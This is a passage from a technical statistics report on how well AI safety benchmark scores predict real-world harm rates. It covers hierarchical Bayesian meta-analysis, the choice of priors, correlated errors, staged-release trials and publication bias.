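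They accept this possibility. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), their response to Oh and colleagues, they support corrections when the necessary information exists, but say most studies don't report how employers originally hired the people tested. A summary published by SIOP, the professional body, gives their advice as "when in doubt, don't correct." Under their principle of conservative estimation, they prefer a small underestimate to a potentially large overestimate.

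### What AI researchers can correct

AI researchers have almost no local estimates for these corrections and no large body of studies from which to build an artifact distribution. Borrowing values from hiring research would make no sense. Even the reliability of supervisors' ratings, which psychologists have studied for decades, remains uncertain. Meta-analysts have commonly used either 0.52, which raises a correlation by 39%, or 0.60, which raises it by 29%.

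The missing information about the range of models could matter even more. Suppose the OpenAI correlation is 0.41 after correcting for counting noise. If the scores of all OpenAI's candidate models varied 10% more than those of the released models, the correlation would rise to 0.44. If they varied twice as much, it would rise to 0.67. OpenAI hasn't published the scores needed to choose between these figures. A researcher should therefore report the uncorrected correlation first and state the assumptions behind any corrected values.

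A cautious regulator would also avoid overstating validity. If the correlation were inflated, the regulator would give too much weight to a good benchmark score and might approve a model without looking for other evidence. But understating validity could lead people to ignore a useful warning.

Developers could estimate the reliability of their outcomes fairly easily. Sackett and colleagues describe a study that measured how fast supermarket cashiers processed items in four separate weeks. The reliability was 0.80 for a single week's speed and 0.95 for all four weeks combined. A developer could do the same with monthly misbehaviour rates for several models over the same months. To estimate range restriction, it would also have to publish the spread of benchmark scores among the candidates it didn't release.

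## Hierarchical Bayesian meta-analysis: letting small studies inform one another

The correlation between OpenAI's benchmark and real use is 0.92 for self-harm, but that figure comes from only four models. The average correlation over eight categories is 0.32, which uses more data but leaves out anything particular to self-harm. A hierarchical Bayesian meta-analysis gives an estimate between a study's own result and the average of all the studies, and it uses the spread among the results to set where the estimate falls.

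Bayesian methods begin with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before anyone looks at the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The credibility interval in validity generalization instead describes how much true correlations vary between settings. In a hierarchical model, the studies' true effects also come from a distribution, and the analyst estimates its centre and width along with the effects.

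### Rubin's eight schools

The best-known example is the statistician Donald Rubin's 1981 analysis of randomised experiments on SAT coaching at eight New Jersey high schools, each of which ran its own programme. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) explains that each school's estimate was the effect of coaching on students' verbal scores, adjusted for their scores on an earlier practice test. The last column below is a new calculation, described later.

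| School | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error | Estimate after partial pooling, if tau is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 14.2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8.1 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 5.0 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.6 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 3.1 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 4.9 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 13.1 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 9.0 |

*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari, 2013) compares three ways of analysing these results. With no pooling, each school keeps its own estimate, so school A's programme adds 28 points and school C's lowers scores by 3. With complete pooling, all eight schools share one effect, estimated at 7.7 points with a standard error of 4.1. Partial pooling moves each school's estimate part of the way towards the average.

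The hierarchical model for partial pooling has two lines:

yⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, σⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here yⱼ is the estimate from school j, σⱼ is its standard error, and θⱼ is the true effect there. The first line describes sampling error. The second describes real differences between schools: μ is the average true effect and τ (tau, the heterogeneity) is the standard deviation of the true effects. If μ and τ were known, the best estimate for a school would be

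wⱼ × yⱼ + (1 − wⱼ) × μ, where wⱼ = τ² / (τ² + σⱼ²).

The weight wⱼ is the share of the estimate that comes from the school's own data. If τ is zero, every weight is zero and the result is complete pooling. As τ grows, the weights approach 1 and the result approaches no pooling.

Suppose τ is 10 points. The average effect, weighted by precision, is then 8.1. School A has a standard error of 15, so its weight is 100/(100 + 225), or 0.31, and its estimate falls from 28 to 14.2. School G's standard error is only 10, so its weight is 0.5 and its estimate falls from 18 to 13.1. The two estimates were 10 points apart and are now about 1 point apart. Schools C and E swap ranks because E's low estimate is more precise than C's and so moves less toward the average.

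Partial pooling assumes that the schools are exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no reason in advance to expect a larger effect in one school than in another. An analyst who knows of a difference that would give such a reason should add it to the model.

### When the best estimate of tau is zero

A common way to estimate tau starts with the statistic Q, the sum of the studies' squared distances from their weighted average, each divided by the study's squared standard error. If the studies differ only because of sampling error, Q averages k − 1, where k is the number of studies. A larger Q suggests real differences. If Q is below k − 1, the usual estimate of tau is zero, as it is for the eight schools, where Q is 4.7 and k − 1 is 7.

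Gelman and colleagues found that complete pooling also predicted best. In a test of predicting each school from the other seven, complete pooling scored 60.8 and the hierarchical model 62.8 (lower is better). They preferred the hierarchical model anyway, because they didn't believe that eight different programmes had exactly the same effect. They would have been uncomfortable giving even odds that coaching worked better in school C than in school A when the only evidence favoured A.

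The eight OpenAI correlations, calculated earlier from the published scores and rates, are in the same position. Partial pooling requires roughly normal errors of known size, so the analysis converts each correlation to Fisher's z. Each correlation covers four models, so its z has a standard error of √(1/(4 − 3)), or 1. The average z is 0.45, which converts back to the pooled correlation of 0.42 reported earlier, with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.82.

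Q is 3.98 on 7 degrees of freedom, so the usual estimate of tau is zero. If the true correlations were identical, Q would be at least this large about 78% of the time. Fisher's standard error is slightly too big for four models (the exact value is 0.91 if the true correlation is zero), but correcting it raises Q only to 4.8.

An estimate of zero is only weak evidence that tau is zero, because studies this noisy would often produce the same estimate if tau were larger. With eight studies that each have a standard error of 1, the usual method would estimate tau as zero 57% of the time if tau were zero, 51% if it were 0.3, and 41% if it were 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for tau runs from 0 to about 1.2, and at 1.2 a benchmark could predict some harms almost perfectly and others in the wrong direction.

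The table shows what happens to each category at two values of tau. If tau is zero, every category has a correlation of 0.42.

| Category | Own correlation | Tau = 0.3 | Tau = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Graphic violence | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Harassment | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
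| Hate | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Sexual content | −0.07 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.71 | 0.33 | −0.21 |

With a tau of 0.3, a category's own data get a weight of 0.09/1.09, or 8%. The correlation for self-harm shrinks from 0.92 to 0.49, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.89. The correlation for violent wrongdoing rises from −0.71 to 0.33. Neither estimate is precise, but each is a more sensible forecast than the category's own correlation. The pooled estimates give a developer almost no reason to trust the benchmark more for one of these categories than for the other.

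The model also forecasts the correlation for a category that nobody has studied. This forecast is uncertain both because the average is uncertain and because categories differ. On Fisher's scale its variance is (1 + τ²)/8 + τ², or 0.226 when τ is 0.3. The new category's true correlation could then be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.88, with about an 83% chance of being above zero. Validity generalization gave only a point estimate of 0.32.

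### Choosing a prior for tau

We don't know that tau is 0.3, so a full Bayesian analysis gives tau its own prior and averages over every value, with more weight on the values that fit the data better. The choice of prior matters a great deal with eight noisy studies, whereas almost any reasonable prior leads to the same answer when there are many precise ones.

A common prior for tau is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Its scale sets how large tau is likely to be. These results use the OpenAI correlations and a flat prior on the average.

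| Prior on tau | Median of tau, before and after the data | Estimate for self-harm | 95% range for a new category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.43 | −0.27 to 0.83 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.34, 0.25 | 0.51 | −0.56 to 0.91 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.67, 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.72 to 0.95 |
| Flat | none, 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.83 to 0.97 |

With a prior scale of 0.1, the median of tau is the same before and after seeing the data. The data added nothing, so an analyst who reported finding little heterogeneity would be reporting an assumption. The median does change under the wider priors, because the eight results are too similar for a very large tau to be likely. The estimate for self-harm is fairly stable across the four rows, but the range for a new category varies much more. A regulator needs that range when considering a harm that nobody has tested.

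Statisticians have debated the default prior for about twenty years. Many older analyses put an inverse-gamma distribution on the variance τ², with very small parameters meant to make it uninformative. Gelman's *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006) showed that when the data allow a τ near zero, the result can depend heavily on exactly how small those parameters are. It recommended a flat prior on τ itself, or a half-t distribution when there are few groups. Polson and Scott's *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012) argued for the half-Cauchy, a version of the half-t with a very long tail. A 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, favoured a half-normal with a scale of 1.

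Analysts who want only a point estimate of tau can use a prior that falls to zero at tau = 0, which keeps the estimate from being exactly zero. This avoids the false certainty of complete pooling, but it doesn't establish how large tau is. The blog post also raises the possibility of using such priors in full Bayesian analyses to make computation easier.

Whether these defaults are suitable depends on the units. A scale of 1 is tiny for SAT points but very wide for Fisher's z, where a tau of 1 would spread the true correlations from about −0.9 to 0.99. For safety benchmarks, a scale of 0.5 seems a reasonable start. It makes extreme differences between categories unlikely but allows for large ones, which are plausible because Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Researchers should also publish the results under a narrower and a wider prior to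 show how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

### Sharing slopes instead of correlations

To estimate how many harmful replies a developer should expect, a researcher needs the slope of the line connecting benchmark scores to harm rates, not just the correlation between them. Slopes can be pooled in the same way.

Williams and colleagues used no pooling when they turned benchmark scores into forecasts. They fitted a separate line for each category, using only three models. Recalculating the slopes from their published figures gives values from −0.96 for sexual content to 0.80 for non-violent wrongdoing. The steep slope for non-violent wrongdoing explains why the forecast for that category was 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 11.4.

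If the eight categories share one slope but keep their own baseline rates, the shared slope is 0.23, so doubling the benchmark failure rate raises the expected production rate by about 17%. The forecast for non-violent wrongdoing rises from 0.7 to about 8. GPT-5.4's failure rate in that category was zero, which has no logarithm, so this calculation uses 0.15%, the rate that reproduces the original forecast. The forecast for sexual content rises from 54 to 73, closer to the actual 110.

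The shared slope reduced the typical error across the eight categories from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold. Most of the improvement came from correcting one very inaccurate forecast, and the shared slope did worse than the separate slopes in four categories. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates would have done slightly better, with a typical error of 1.4-fold. Pooling therefore removed an error caused by overfitting, but it couldn't make the benchmark more informative. This calculation used outcomes that were already public, so it isn't a fair test of the method. A partially pooled model would have put each category's slope somewhere between its separate estimate and the shared slope of 0.23.

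### A model from benchmark failures to incidents

The same approach can connect benchmark scores to incident records. For AI model m and harm category c, a full version has six lines:

1. failures ~ Binomial(prompts, p)
2. log(p / (1 − p)) = category average + s, with s ~ Normal(0, ω²)
3. incidents ~ Negative binomial(mean M, extra variation α)
4. log M = log(exposure) + log(reporting probability) + a + b × s
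5. b ~ Normal(β, τ²)
6. priors on ω, α, a, β, τ and the reporting probabilities

Failures, prompts, p, s, incidents, exposure, reporting probability and M each have a separate value for every combination of model and category. The baseline a and the slope b vary only by category.

Line 1 treats the number of benchmark failures as a sample from the model's true failure rate p. Line 2 converts p to log odds, which can take any value, and calls the model's distance from the category average s. A positive s means the model fails more often than average. Because later lines use s instead of the observed score, the analysis accounts for the noise in a short benchmark without a separate correction. It cannot detect a grader that is harsher on one developer's models, and it accounts for near-duplicate prompts only if the analyst groups them.

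Lines 3 and 4 are the count model described earlier with a term added for reporting. The expression a + b × s is the logarithm of the harm rate. The slope b is the quantity of interest. If it is zero, scores do not help predict harm in that category.

Line 5 pools the categories by drawing their slopes from a shared distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. Here τ measures how much the slopes differ, so it isn't comparable with the values on Fisher's scale. To combine several studies, the analyst can add a layer in which the slopes for each benchmark or developer vary around their own average. The version above treats the categories' errors as independent, although in the OpenAI data they come from the same four models.

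| Part of the model | Data that inform it | When it depends mostly on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| True scores, s | Benchmark results | No model fails, so nothing separates their scores |
| Exposure | Usage figures, ideally by subject | The developer publishes none |
| Reporting probability | An audit of sampled conversations | There are only incident counts |
| Slope for one category, b | Several models with different scores | There are few models |
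| Average slope, β | Many categories or studies | There are few, or their slopes are all noisy |
| Heterogeneity, τ | The spread of many well-measured slopes | There are few slopes, or noisy ones |
| Extra variation, α | Many models with similar scores | There are few models |

The hierarchical model can include extremism, which the correlation analysis had to leave out. All four OpenAI models had perfect scores on it, so the category's own data provide almost no information about its slope. The hierarchical model would estimate that slope from the other categories, with a wide interval reflecting the lack of direct evidence. The estimate should therefore not be read as a finding about extremism.

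Reporting causes a deeper problem. Suppose better-known models have worse scores and attract more reports, so the logarithm of the reporting probability rises by g for each unit of score. The score then affects the recorded incident counts only through b + g. In the earlier example with unequal reporting, each percentage point of benchmark failures multiplied recorded incidents by 1.73, which makes b + g equal to 0.55. The true multiplier was 1.32, so b was about 0.28, but a b of 0 or 0.55 would fit the counts equally well with a different g.

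A prior on g accounts for the uncertainty about g but doesn't remove it. If an analyst thinks g is probably within 0.6 of zero (a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.3) and puts a flat prior on b, the interval for b can't get narrower than 0.55 ± 0.59, even with a million incidents. That interval corresponds to a multiplier of 0.96 to 3.1 for each point. Adding categories doesn't help if the same reporting bias affects all of them, because all of that bias ends up in the average slope β. If the bias differs between categories, some of it will appear as heterogeneity instead. An audit that measured reporting for each model would reduce this uncertainty more than a much larger incident database would.

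The OpenAI data avoid most of this difficulty because the company graded its own sample. Exposure is the number of replies sampled, and the "reporting probability" is the chance that the grader notices a bad reply. A pooled analysis could combine such data with incident counts for other developers' models. But if the two sources have no models or benchmarks in common, only the assumption in line 5 connects them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* about leaderboards for AI agents, where many model-task combinations are missing. A hierarchical prior can still produce an estimate for weakly supported comparisons, but it "cannot supply empirical identification between disconnected components".

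### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation today

AI researchers already use the part of this model that describes scores. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models correct answers as binomial and partially pools the log odds across subjects. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had estimated success rates of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would mostly reflect reasoning, which had about five times as many, while the hierarchical estimate of overall performance fell midway between the two rates.

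Luettgau and colleagues gave the differences between subjects a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. The two subjects differed by about 1.8 in log odds, and with thousands of questions the data easily outweighed the prior. The same prior would determine the result in a study of four models. Luettgau and colleagues also propose calling two models equivalent when one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would be dangerous for small safety studies, because a wide enough interval will contain almost any other.

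A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from the best simpler method, which resamples whole groups of questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) found that related regression models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently. These models require more assumptions, but analysts can check some of them.

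Models called "hierarchical" can pool data to quite different degrees. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (first posted in October 2025), Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) use software to group prompts with similar meanings. All the prompts in a group share one success rate, which is complete pooling, but each group's rate has its own flat prior, so the groups don't inform one another. Their method predicted held-out results better on four sets of attacks against two small models. They also showed that treating every prompt as independent could overstate the effective sample size by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

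Flat priors can inflate estimates when attacks rarely succeed. If an attack never succeeds in 25 attempts, a flat prior gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 27, or 3.7%. In Llewellyn and colleagues' comparison, putting a separate flat prior on every prompt raised the estimated success rate of one type of attack from 4% to 7%. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also gives each prompt its own prior, and uses the results to decide which prompts to run again. Partial pooling would lower the estimate for a prompt with few attempts when the model always refuses many similar prompts.

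A strong prior can also produce the conclusion by itself. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated two models, A and B, that differed on only one of three tasks, with 200 questions on that task. An ordinary interval for the difference included zero, while the hierarchical analysis correctly showed that B was better. But the prior carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and was centred on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, so the analysis would have favoured B even if the two models had given identical answers.

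The closest match to the eight-schools model is in Pilditch (2026), *Knowing When to Stop*, which tests whether an evaluation can end early without changing its result. Pilditch ran nine evaluations to the end and compared each full score with the score when the software would have stopped. Analysed separately, six of the nine showed a negligible difference and three were undecided. The hierarchical model estimated the average difference as 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a tau of 0.001, and all nine differences then counted as negligible. Four sets of priors gave the same decisions.

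The priors hardly mattered in Pilditch's analysis, although it had only one more study than the OpenAI data has categories, because its estimates were more precise. Most of its nine differences had standard errors well below 0.02, the largest difference Pilditch considered negligible, while each OpenAI correlation has a standard error larger than any plausible tau. Measuring the existing OpenAI categories with more models would therefore help much more than adding new categories with four models each.

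One of the three undecided evaluations also shows the risk of assuming exchangeability. It had the largest gap on its original scale, which Pilditch traces to a known mismatch: the software stopped based on the most common score, but the comparison used the average score. The hierarchical model still pulled that evaluation towards the others. This mattered little because the gap was small. In a safety study, though, partial pooling could hide a category where the benchmark fails for a known reason, such as having no prompts that involve software tools. The analyst should include that reason in the model instead of relying on tau to account for it.

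Larger projects pool scores across whole benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each prompt in eight safety benchmarks from the answers of up to 192 language models. It leaves out prompts that every model answered the same way, since these can't help rank the models. Hardy and colleagues combined nine benchmarks for AI agents and projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine would raise the reliability of model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75, while adding more tasks of the same kind would raise it by at most about 0.10.

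None of these analyses includes an incident count, a measure of exposure or a slope linking scores to incidents. Hardy and colleagues come nearest to testing a forecast, by checking their estimates against four benchmarks they had left out, but make clear that this isn't evidence about performance in deployment. The data for a first attempt at this missing part may already exist inside OpenAI. Sheahan and Carroll found an average rank correlation of 0.57 between public and production rates across 18 categories, which was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002). A hierarchical model of the underlying counts would also estimate how much the link varies between categories and give a forecast for a new category.

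## When the studies share models, makers and selection, and how to design around it

Pooling averages out errors only when the errors are independent. The eight OpenAI categories share four models, one grader and one stream of users, so anything unusual about GPT-5.4 or its users can shift several results at once. Grading another million conversations from the same models wouldn't remove these shared errors. More data also can't remove the biases that arise when developers fix models with bad scores or researchers publish only the results they hoped for.

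### Errors that move together

If the errors in the eight categories' correlations have an average correlation of 0.3 with one another, the design effect, calculated as it was earlier for similar prompts, is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The eight categories then carry as much information as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent studies. The interval around the pooled correlation of 0.42 widens from (−0.24, 0.82) to (−0.65, 0.93). Adding categories would hardly help, because the effective number of studies cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

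Shared errors also hide real differences. If all eight results are too high by the same amount, the gaps between them don't change, so the results look more consistent than those of independent studies would. The estimate of tau is still zero with an assumed error correlation of 0.3, but it rises to 0.26 on Fisher's scale with a correlation of 0.5.

The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. If benchmark scores and production rates were unrelated, the correlation between the errors in two categories would roughly equal the correlation between their benchmark scores multiplied by the correlation between their production rates. Across the 28 pairs of categories in OpenAI's published figures, the benchmark scores have an average correlation of 0.52. The production rates average −0.08, because wrongdoing and self-harm became rarer while hate and graphic violence became more common. The products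 average 0.04, which would make the eight categories worth about six independent studies, but four models are too few for a reliable estimate. This check also can't detect anything that makes OpenAI's benchmark more or less predictive than other benchmarks across all categories.

Accounting for a feature that studies share can make a pooled average much less certain. Fernández-Castilla, Maes and colleagues (2018), in *A demonstration and evaluation of the use of cross-classified random-effects models*, pooled 68 estimates of the difference in loneliness between older men and women, drawn from 57 studies that used seven loneliness scales between them. When the analysis allowed only for differences between and within studies, the average difference had a standard error of 0.026 and was just significant. When it also allowed for differences between scales, the standard error rose to 0.084 and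 the result was no longer significant. Studies and scales are crossed factors, meaning that one study can use several scales and one scale can appear in many studies.

A pool of AI studies would have a similar structure, since one benchmark may appear in studies of several developers and one model in studies of several benchmarks. A crossed analysis gives each factor its own term:

Fisher's z = average + benchmark effect + developer effect + study effect + sampling error.

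If benchmarks differ widely in how well they predict harm, a precise estimate of the average requires more benchmarks, not just more studies of the existing ones.

Researchers can do something similar within one study by giving each AI model a term that raises or lowers its harm rates in every category together. With the figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, this changes the shared slope only from 0.23 to 0.26 but raises its standard error from 0.16 to 0.23. Because the model terms absorb any overall difference between models, the slope no longer reflects whether a model with better overall scores also causes less harm overall, which is a large part of what a regulator wants to know.

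Robust variance estimation is an alternative when nobody knows how strongly the errors correlate. The analyst groups the results that may share errors, such as all those from one study, and guesses the correlation within each group (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2021, *Meta-analysis with Robust Variance Estimation*). The guess affects how much weight each result gets, but the standard error is calculated from how far the groups' results fall from the average, so it remains valid even if the guess is wrong. *Vices and vegetables*, a meta-analysis of health beliefs, used this method to pool 252 correlations from 59 independent samples.

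The method needs many independent groups, and the eight OpenAI categories form only one. *Small sample adjustments for robust variance estimation with meta-regression* (2015) offers corrections for small pools, but according to *The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults*, the corrected p-values are still unreliable below 4 degrees of freedom. A large pool can also have few independent groups. In the 2021 mailing-list thread *Does clubSandwich::coef_test() handle crossed random-effects?*, Keyhan asked why an analysis of 51 studies had only 4.76 degrees of freedom. Pustejovsky replied that the software had probably grouped the results by measurement scale, and guessed that there were only six or seven scales. For crossed data, Pustejovsky recommended modelling the dependence directly and checking how much the conclusions change under different assumptions.

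Related AI models can also duplicate one another. *PhyloLM* (2024) used short samples of language models' output to estimate how closely the models are related, and these estimates predicted about 48% of the variance in their benchmark performance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the outputs of 38 models to predict which of them fail together. Suppose a study has 12 models in three families of four, and family accounts for half the variation in both scores and harm rates. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.75, so the 12 models provide about as much information as 7 unrelated ones. Adding a model from a new developer therefore usually helps more than adding another version of a model already in the study. Using different graders for the benchmark and for real conversations would also help.

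### When a bad score prompts a fix

A benchmark can appear useless because developers act on its results. In this invented example, a pre-release test perfectly predicts how much harm four models would cause, and the developer adds a filter to the two with the worst scores.

| Model | Failure rate before release | Harms per million conversations, no filter | Harms per million after the developer's decision |
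|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8% | 8 | 2 |
| D | 12% | 12 | 3 |

The filter lowers the correlation between the failure rate and harm from 1 to 0.04. A researcher who knew only the original scores and the final harm rates would conclude that the test predicted nothing, even though the developer had used it to prevent most of the harm.

The best remedy is to record the score of the version that people used. Evaluators should test the model again if the developer retrained it, and run the benchmark with any filter the developer added. They should also use the same instructions and software tools as the released product.

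*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores change when models run through scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps. It tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. One scaffold, which split each question into parts, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the changes may reflect the test format more than real safety. Either way, ranking released products by the scores of their bare models could put them in the wrong order.

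Some safeguards, such as account bans and human review, can't be part of a benchmark run. Researchers need a record of when the developer introduced each safeguard and which harms it covers. They can then compare models with similar safeguards or add the safeguards to the regression. Coding each safeguard only as present or absent is crude, because one filter may block far more than another.

Developers could do better by grading the replies that their filters block, which would let them measure the rate of bad replies before filtering. That rate is the right outcome for a benchmark run on the bare model. If the benchmark is run on the whole product, the right outcome is the rate of bad replies that reach users. When the bare-model benchmark predicts the rate before filtering well, and the rate reaching users is low everywhere, both the benchmark and the filters are working.

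### Capability and usage

Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite evidence that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites such evidence too. Capability probably also affects harm, in both directions. A more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it may also attract more users, take on riskier tasks and give criminals better help.

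Suppose capability has a correlation of −0.7 with benchmark failures and −0.5 with the harm rate. Failures and harm would then have a correlation of 0.35 even if nothing else connected them. If capability instead raised the harm rate, with a correlation of 0.5, that correlation would be −0.35, which could hide a real link between failures and harm.

A partial correlation removes the influence of capability:

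partial r = (r_sh − r_sc × r_hc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_hc²)),

where s is the benchmark failure rate, h is the harm rate and c is capability. In the second case, an observed correlation of zero between failures and harm would become 0.57. But each variable an analyst adjusts for uses up one model's worth of information. The standard error on Fisher's scale becomes √(1/(n − 4)), which has no value for four models. Adjusting for usage as well would cost one more model.

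Whether to adjust for capability depends on how the score will be used. A customer choosing between two models can benefit from a score that predicts harm only because it reflects capability. A developer who retrains a model to improve its score needs to know whether the improvement will reduce harm, and a correlation across existing models can't show that, even when adjusted for every measured difference between them.

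### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for a slower outcome. In colon cancer trials, disease-free survival can stand in for overall survival. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* separates two questions. The first is whether patients with longer disease-free survival also live longer, which they might only because they were healthier to begin with. The second, which matters more to someone choosing a treatment, is whether a treatment's effect on disease-free survival predicts its effect on overall survival.

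In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate must capture the treatment's full effect on the final outcome. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that this was difficult to verify in one trial, mainly because of low statistical power. Daniels and Hughes in 1997, and Buyse and colleagues in 2000, therefore developed ways to combine many trials. The main difference, according to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, is that Buyse and colleagues model the outcomes in each arm of a trial, while Daniels and Hughes model the differences between arms.

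Jackson, Sweeting and colleagues (2025), in *A New Frequentist Implementation of the Daniels and Hughes Bivariate Meta‐Analysis Model*, give the central equation:

θᵢ ~ Normal(α + βγᵢ, τ²),

where γᵢ is the treatment's true effect on the surrogate in trial i and θᵢ is its true effect on the final outcome. The analysis also allows for sampling error in both effects and for any correlation between those errors. For a perfect surrogate, α is zero, so a treatment that doesn't change the surrogate doesn't change the outcome. The slope β is not zero, and τ is zero, so the effect on the surrogate determines the effect on the outcome exactly. Jackson and colleagues say it is an open question how far a useful surrogate can depart from this ideal.

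### Staged releases as trials

An AI developer could apply the same method to staged releases, in which only some users get a new version at first:

1. Assign users at random to the old or the new version during the same weeks.
2. Run the benchmark on both versions and record the change in the failure rate.
3. Grade a random sample of replies from each group and record the change in the harm rate.
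4. Repeat this for many releases and fit the Daniels and Hughes line to the pairs of changes.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar in what they ask for and how likely they are to report a problem. A news story or a holiday affects both groups, so its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. Technology companies already use this kind of data commercially. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses past randomised experiments to find short-term measures that track a long-term outcome. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) gives subscriber retention and long-term revenue as examples of outcomes that a single experiment measures poorly.

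The comparison is most informative when the two versions differ only in their safety training or filters, but a new model is usually more capable too. If harm changes between versions with the same benchmark score, α will differ from zero, which suggests that something the benchmark doesn't measure caused the change. The link between benchmark scores and harm may also depend on the type of change. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* used a hierarchical version of the method in which classes of treatment have separate but related slopes. AI researchers could do the same for retraining, filters and new instructions.

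Suppose the old version gives 50 harmful replies per 100,000 and the new one gives 40. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a developer would need about 700,000 graded replies from each group, about the size of the GPT-5.4 sample in the study by Williams and colleagues. A large developer could grade that many for every release. If incidents are recorded at a rate of 0.1 per million conversations, detecting the same 20% drop would take about 3.5 billion conversations per group. Staged releases can therefore connect benchmark scores to graded misbehaviour, but usually not to incident reports. They also miss harms that take longer to develop than the release lasts, and harms to people other than the users, unless someone can trace them to a version.

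### Predicting the next generation of models

A link that held for older models may not hold for new ones. The direct test is to fit the link on older generations, forecast every model in the next one, and compare the forecasts with what happens. Williams and colleagues did this once, for GPT-5.4.

Leaving out individual models at random is a much easier test, because close relatives of each omitted model remain in the data. In *PhyloLM*, predictions based on relatedness had an average correlation of 0.64 with actual benchmark scores even within model families. An analysis could therefore predict an omitted model's results quite well from its relatives and still fail on the next generation of models.

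Each new generation of models provides one test, however many categories it covers. With five generations, a researcher can use the first two to predict the third, the first three to predict the fourth, and the first four to predict the fifth. The errors show how much the link between benchmark scores and incidents tends to shift between generations, and a forecast for the sixth should be at least that uncertain. The researcher should also compare each set of forecasts with a forecast that nothing will change.

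Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* why more data from the old generations can't replace this test. The same observations can fit two rules that disagree only about cases nobody has seen. For example, "this score predicts harm" and "this score predicts harm in chatbots that don't use software tools" fit data from chatbots without tools equally well. Reynolds recommends checking whether a pattern holds in a new family of systems, a new place or a new period, depending on where someone wants to apply it. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their results, which cover only GPT-5 models, don't show that their method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

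Forecasts from old models may still be good enough for small updates. Vaccaro and colleagues study how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm, which requires slow experiments with human participants. For minor new versions, they propose estimating the increase by regression on benchmark scores. Researchers would repeat the experiments as spot checks and whenever a forecast crossed a danger threshold.

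### Missing studies and flexible matching

If researchers publish mainly the studies that find a link, pooling produces a precise but inflated estimate. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3 and every study has ten models. If researchers publish every statistically significant positive result and one in ten of the others, the pooled correlation will approach 0.56 as studies accumulate. If the true correlation is zero, the pooled correlation will approach 0.16, which would be significant in a large enough pool.

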